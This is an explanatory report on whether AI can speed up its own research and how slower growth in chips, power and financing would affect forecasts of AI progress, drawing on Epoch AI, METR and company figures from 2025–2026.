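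The computation used to develop an innovation is also rising, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that took a meaningful amount. If this continues to 2028, a typical innovation of this kind will need about 10²⁴ FLOP. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, running at a quarter of their peak speed, could do that in about 40 minutes. With half of them on research, the company could run more than 6,000 such sets of experiments a year. But if the requirement kept growing for another five years and the number of chips didn't, it could run only about 65 sets a year.

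That projection is probably too pessimistic, because researchers use more compute partly because they have it. With fewer chips, they would run smaller tests and look for methods that take little compute to develop. Still, a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would probably notice the limit only after several years, when it had used up the ideas it could test with little compute.

### What the companies reported in 2026

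The evidence that AI already speeds up research comes mostly from the companies that sell it. Cunningham and colleagues collected the main figures:

| Source | Finding | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| METR, which tests AI systems | Technical workers 1.4 to 2 times as productive | Workers' own estimates |
| Anthropic, on Claude Mythos Preview | Staff about 4 times as productive | Workers' own estimates |
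| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day up about 8-fold since 2024 | Company's internal count |
| Anthropic | Claude beat human researchers in 64 percent of research decisions, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models | Company's internal test |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute used for internal coding inference up 100-fold in six months | Company's statement |

These measures all point the same way, but they are hard to convert into a faster rate of discovery. People can misjudge their own productivity. When METR timed experienced programmers in 2025, AI tools slowed them down. An eightfold increase in code is far from an eightfold increase in useful ideas. And coding inference must have started at 1 percent or less of OpenAI's research compute, since its share can't exceed 100 percent.

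Anthropic also has commercial reasons to emphasise its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's stock-market filing as putting self-improving AI at the core of its business plan. Even if Anthropic's figures are all accurate, they describe a company whose spending on training, research and internal use had grown about fivefold in a year. None of these reports shows what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

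The gains are also uneven across tasks. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people on well-defined optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. This unevenness could produce a brief spurt in progress. If two necessary steps in training a model use equal amounts of compute and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles, and further gains have to come from the other step.

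### The threshold for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how much AI would have to help for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or chips. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, which includes both people and experiments, have each tripled every year. Because discoveries get harder, each further tripling of efficiency has taken three times as much effort as the last. If staff and chips stop growing, better AI has to provide the increase in effort.

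They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the common benchmark scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points:

6.5 × ln 3 ≈ 7.1

For those seven points to triple research effort, each one has to raise it by about 15 percent:

ln 3 ÷ 7.1 ≈ 0.15

Above this threshold, progress would accelerate. Below it, progress would gradually slow down.

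The observed effect appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not yet found a clear benefit from AI in engineering work. If Anthropic's staff have become four times as productive since then, the gain per point is about 9 percent (ln 4 ÷ 16). To reach the threshold, their productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold over the same 16 points.

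Even 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to labour, which is one part of research. If labour accounts for a third of research output, making labour four times as productive raises output by about 60 percent, or 3 percent per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and research effort grows at the same rate as before, the threshold would fall from 15 to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent gain. But tenfold is probably too high for a laboratory that can't get more chips, so the threefold rate seems better.

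A self-sustaining acceleration therefore probably hadn't begun by September 2026, when Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate. They expect the effect of each point to keep rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the supply of chips stays fixed, however, a shortage of experiments would eventually reduce the effect. Automated research could plausibly make progress a few times faster for a while, but the evidence that it could sustain that pace for many years on the same chips is much weaker.

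Laboratories could answer the question more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. Using AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

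## Forecasts of AI progress if compute growth slows

A laboratory with automated researchers would still need chips for its experiments, so most forecasts of AI progress depend on how fast compute grows. Forecasters disagree about when that growth will slow, and even more about how much a slowdown would affect progress.

### A forecast from 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That would be as large a step up from the models of 2024 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2. Epoch AI expected electric power to run short first, then chip manufacturing capacity.

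They also looked at latency, the delay as data moves through and between chips. Training steps have to follow one another, so beyond some point extra chips can't make a run any faster. They estimated that latency limits training runs to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, 15 to 500 times larger than the run they forecast.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's. The table shows when training runs would reach that size at several growth rates.

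| Yearly growth | Basis | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Estimate since 2020 | Spring 2029 |
| 4-fold | Estimate made in 2024 | Late 2029 |
| 3.3-fold | Growth of the largest data centre | Mid-2030 |
| 2-fold | A marked slowdown | Early 2034 |

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* is the source of the fourfold rate. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which gives the 3.3-fold rate. The forecast therefore still looks plausible, but it leaves little room for a slowdown.

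### Power or chips

By March 2026, chips had become a tighter limit than data-centre power. Chiam and colleagues listed power and packaging among the earlier constraints and wrote that the industry was now firmly in a "silicon shortage phase".

Power can still be the limit for a particular company or place. A chip can go to any data centre that export rules allow, so a shortage of N3 wafers affects every buyer. Electricity must be available where the chips are, but companies can get around a local shortage by building elsewhere. Fluidstack, which rents out computing capacity, is assembling 1.43 gigawatts for Anthropic from five sites, the largest of which has 430 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that a site with a large grid connection and permits is worth far more than an empty plot. Anthropic and Fluidstack worked with several developers because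 each already had some of these scarce sites.

Spreading out works well for inference, because each request needs only a small group of chips. A training run is harder to divide, because all its chips have to exchange data constantly. By the earlier estimate, a gigawatt runs about 360,000 Rubin chips, each doing 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. If 8-bit arithmetic doubles this speed and training achieves 35 percent of the peak, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about seven gigawatts for nine months. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

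The main limit on compute growth can also change from year to year. Cloud companies had planned their power supply years ahead, which helps explain why chips were scarcer than power in 2026. If TSMC's new fabs open on time but grid connections are late, power could be scarcer again by 2029.

Across the industry, data centres could run short before lithography machines do. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. If half of the world's EUV machines make AI chips, they could supply about 108 gigawatts of chips a year by then, enough to fill 156 gigawatts of data centres in 17 months.

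### Larger projects take longer

In a 2025 Epoch AI essay, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argue that compute growth will slow even if no resource runs out, because each larger project takes longer and investors want to see results before they pay for the next one.

An investor who was certain that more compute would pay off might spend everything at once. An economic model called GATE puts the best investment in AI today at $25 trillion, a result that Edelman and Ho call dubious. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion in 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to increase compute perhaps tenfold, release products, check the returns and then decide again. The length of each round depends on what has to be built:

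| A laboratory's investment | What it has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Greatly expand an existing fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

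Renting GPUs takes almost no time because cloud companies already own them, and some accept reservations a few hours ahead. A new fab takes about three years to build, plus time to get permits and raise output. Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

By one estimate, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With longer lead times, the projected date is around 2035.

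A simple calculation gives about the same delay. Suppose every round multiplies OpenAI's compute by 2.2, and a round takes a year at first and a year longer for each tenfold increase. Compute would then grow only 1.5-fold a year at $150 billion, when a round takes two years, and 1.3-fold a year at a trillion dollars. OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars after about ten years instead of five. If each tenfold increase added only four months to a round, which Edelman and Ho consider plausible, the delay would be less than two years instead of five.

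They mention other reasons the effect could be smaller. Investors may learn to judge returns before a product is released. A government could pay for a crash programme, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, a project that normally takes one to two years. The argument also applies to a laboratory's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold for another year or two if they took a larger share of it.

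The weakest assumption is that investors will wait for one project to finish before committing to the next. If they don't, lead times delay the first results of an expansion but don't slow its pace. A company that starts a new data centre every year will open one every year once the first is finished, even if each takes three years to build.

### Spending since the forecast

OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025. Growth of 2.2-fold would have brought that to about $29 billion in 2026, but the company has committed to spending roughly $50 billion, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

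Evidence of returns also came sooner than Edelman and Ho expected. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, earned mostly on chips from earlier rounds of investment. Investors could therefore see strong demand without waiting for the new data centres to open.

The world's total supply of AI compute has grown more slowly than the leading laboratories' spending. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of new AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the change isn't statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Rubin chips arrive in volume. Once OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer take a larger share of the total, the industry's capital expenditure would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to keep their compute growing fourfold a year.

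### Whether investors will keep paying

The largest cloud companies have nearly reached the point where their own businesses can't pay for the expansion. Epoch AI compared the capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with the cash from their operations. Spending was growing 70 percent a year and cash 23 percent, so the two would be equal around the third quarter of 2026, leaving no free cash flow. On the same trends, Meta's free cash flow would have stayed positive until the third quarter of 2027.

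Meta's free cash flow turned negative a year earlier than that. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, reports that Meta's shares fell 7 percent in October after it announced this result, even though its revenue had beaten expectations. Meta still had $82 billion in cash and securities, so it was in no danger of running out of cash. But it and its rivals increasingly depend on outside funding. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash flow alone*.

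Companies borrowed more than $500 billion for AI in the first eleven months of 2026, and lenders have become pickier. AI bond prices have been falling since October, according to CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. The table shows how much the extra interest buyers demanded over safe benchmark bonds rose in three months.

| Borrower | Median increase, in percentage points |
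|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave, bonds without collateral | 5.57 |

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, would now have to pay around 17.5 percent on new bonds without collateral. It expects to pay 7 to 7.5 percent on its next loan, secured by Nvidia chips. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion, so borrowing that amount at 17.5 percent instead of 7.5 percent would add $3.8 billion a year in interest, about a third of the rent the data centre could charge. CoreWeave can still expand as long as lenders accept its chips as collateral. For Alphabet or Amazon, the rise in borrowing costs is too small to affect any decision.

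In August, before the selloff, Epoch AI argued that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. It cited how Anthropic had obtained more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs without paying upfront. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The investors without this protection, who are also last in line for repayment, receive 8.5 percent interest, while most of the others receive 5.75 percent. Lenders provided another $15.2 billion for the five Fluidstack sites, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent.

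These deals show that a young company can borrow enormous sums if its suppliers share the risk. But Broadcom and Google also earn money from AI chips, so a slump severe enough to stop Anthropic's payments would probably hurt them too. The guarantees therefore protect lenders less than they appear to.

The returns are real, though it's unclear whether they are large enough. Cloud revenue at Microsoft, Google and Amazon reached $126 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 38 percent from a year earlier, according to Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill*. Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026) cites forecasts that the five companies' yearly capital expenditure will rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, while their operating cash flow will rise by only $340 billion.

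Analysts expect the spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the average forecasts in the table below. The last column is an estimate of how fast the world's AI compute would grow under these forecasts, assuming compute triples in 2026, AI's share of the spending stays the same, a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year, and no chips are retired.

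| Year | Capital expenditure | Growth in total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $777 billion | 3-fold |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 2.2-fold |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 1.8-fold |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 1.5-fold |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 1.5-fold |

Even if spending stayed flat, total compute would grow ninefold in four years. Forecasts this far ahead deserve little confidence. Between January and July 2026, analysts raised even their forecast of 2026 spending from $485 billion to about $730 billion.

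The Information claimed that capital had become the bottleneck in its report on a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies, including CoreWeave. That may well be true for those companies. But if CoreWeave can't pay for its chips while chips are scarce, a richer company will buy them, and the world's total compute will hardly change. Tighter finance would reduce the total in the short run only if the largest buyers cut back too. It could have a larger effect on supply at the end of the decade, because doubts about future demand make TSMC and ASML less willing to expand now.

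### From slower compute to shorter time horizons

The organisation METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon for software tasks at a 50 percent success rate doubled about every seven months. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculate how this trend would change if compute grew more slowly.

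They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments. More experimental compute speeds up progress, while each discovery makes the next one harder. If experimental compute keeps growing at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency settles into steady growth too:

growth of efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much extra compute speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly discoveries get harder. If laboratories keep dividing their compute between experiments and training in the same proportions, the two effects combine into

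growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1 percent. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving the growth of something that quadruples every year leaves it doubling every year. If γ, λ and β stay constant, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon.

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose methods were nearly the same. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted well across about four orders of magnitude of compute and gave a γ of about 0.45. At that value, doubling the time horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute. The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicted, which suggests that γ may fall as models grow.

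The rest of the argument has less support. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, but so did many other things, including the number of researchers. The comparison within model families shows that larger training runs help, but it can't show that experimental compute drives better algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues used for their forecast OpenAI's own spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. The projections imply that compute growth slows from about 2028.

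| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if γ falls | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because models reach them after more years of slow growth. The dates are uncertain because OpenAI has sharply increased its spending since then. The last row matters more, as it shows that a slight bend in the trend line, which is consistent with the data, lengthens the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

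### Compute growth falls from fivefold to twofold

Suppose that training compute has been growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, and that compute growth then falls to twofold. If researchers keep finding improvements at the same rate, effective compute grows sixfold a year instead of 15-fold. But if efficiency slows in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, its growth falls from threefold to

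3^(ln 2 ÷ ln 5) ≈ 1.6

a year. The table uses their γ to translate effective compute into time horizons.

| | Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Wait for a 1,000-fold rise | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 5× | 3× | 15× | 2.6 years | 7 months |
| Only compute slows | 2× | 3× | 6× | 3.9 years | 10 months |
| Both slow | 2× | 1.6× | 3.2× | 5.9 years | 16 months |

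The seven months in the top row match METR's trend up to 2025, though the fivefold and threefold rates are round numbers. If both rates slow, every milestone takes more than twice as long. About 40 percent of the extra wait for a 1,000-fold rise comes directly from slower compute growth, and the rest comes from its effect on algorithms.

The middle row may describe the start of a slowdown better than it does the later years. Researchers would still have promising ideas from earlier experiments, and a laboratory could enlarge its training runs for a time by cutting other research. Whitfill and colleagues expect efficiency to adjust within months, which seems too fast if researchers can still find good ideas that need little compute to test.

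### Measured progress

AI progress had shown no sign of slowing by autumn 2026. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, reported a time horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1. If time horizons had doubled every 218 days, as the paper estimated, models would have reached about three hours by spring 2026. METR instead measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, although it had revised its task set in the meantime.

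With γ at 0.45, such a jump would require effective compute to grow roughly 200-fold a year. Physical compute grew far more slowly, so either training methods for agents improved extraordinarily quickly, or time horizons no longer depend on effective compute as they did before. Either way, a formula fitted to the years up to 2025 would have badly underestimated progress in the next year.

METR also says that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To measure a one-month horizon, it would need month-long tasks and a way to know how long people take to do them. Its current tasks are also mostly in software. If models' horizons were ten times shorter on messier work, they would reach a given horizon about two years later at the old doubling time. A longer doubling time matters more for distant milestones, because every later doubling takes longer.

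The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, shows steadier progress. If tripling efficiency adds about seven points, as estimated earlier, the three cases in the table above correspond to about 18, 12 and 8 points a year. Epoch AI measured about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. Various combinations of compute and efficiency growth fit that rate, such as compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency a little under twofold. Epoch AI adopted a new statistical method for the index in November 2026, so newer scores may not be exactly comparable with older ones.

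Neither measure tests the slowdown models yet, because the leading laboratories' compute was still growing three- to fourfold a year.

### Why the forecasts differ

Even within Epoch AI, researchers have reached different conclusions. *AI in 2030*, from the same year as the essay on lead times, argues that growth in compute, investment and energy will probably continue until 2030. It names investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy as credible reasons for a slowdown. In May 2026, Josh You wrote that fourfold growth at the leading laboratories couldn't last unless AI transformed the economy. He saw no reason to expect progress to stop abruptly in 2029, because chips would keep improving and companies could keep training new models with the compute they had.

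These authors mostly disagree about how long investors will pay for faster growth. Forecasts of how a slowdown would affect AI depend more on whether AI can take over research. In its 2025 paper, METR expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, though more investment in algorithms would partly compensate. It also expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would help AI reach one-month tasks sooner. Claude Mythos Preview may already have a horizon close to tens of hours.

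Whitfill and colleagues leave automation out of their main forecast and say their model would no longer apply if AI research began to accelerate itself without more compute. In a variant that includes research staff, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizons by 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is small because they assume staff numbers grow only 1.6-fold a year.

The number of automated researchers could grow much faster than human staff. In the same variant, if research labour grew tenfold a year and compute doubled each year, time horizons would grow about as fast as they do with human staff and fivefold annual compute growth. But this variant assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between compute and labour. If the true elasticity is lower, the delays would be closer to those in the main forecast.
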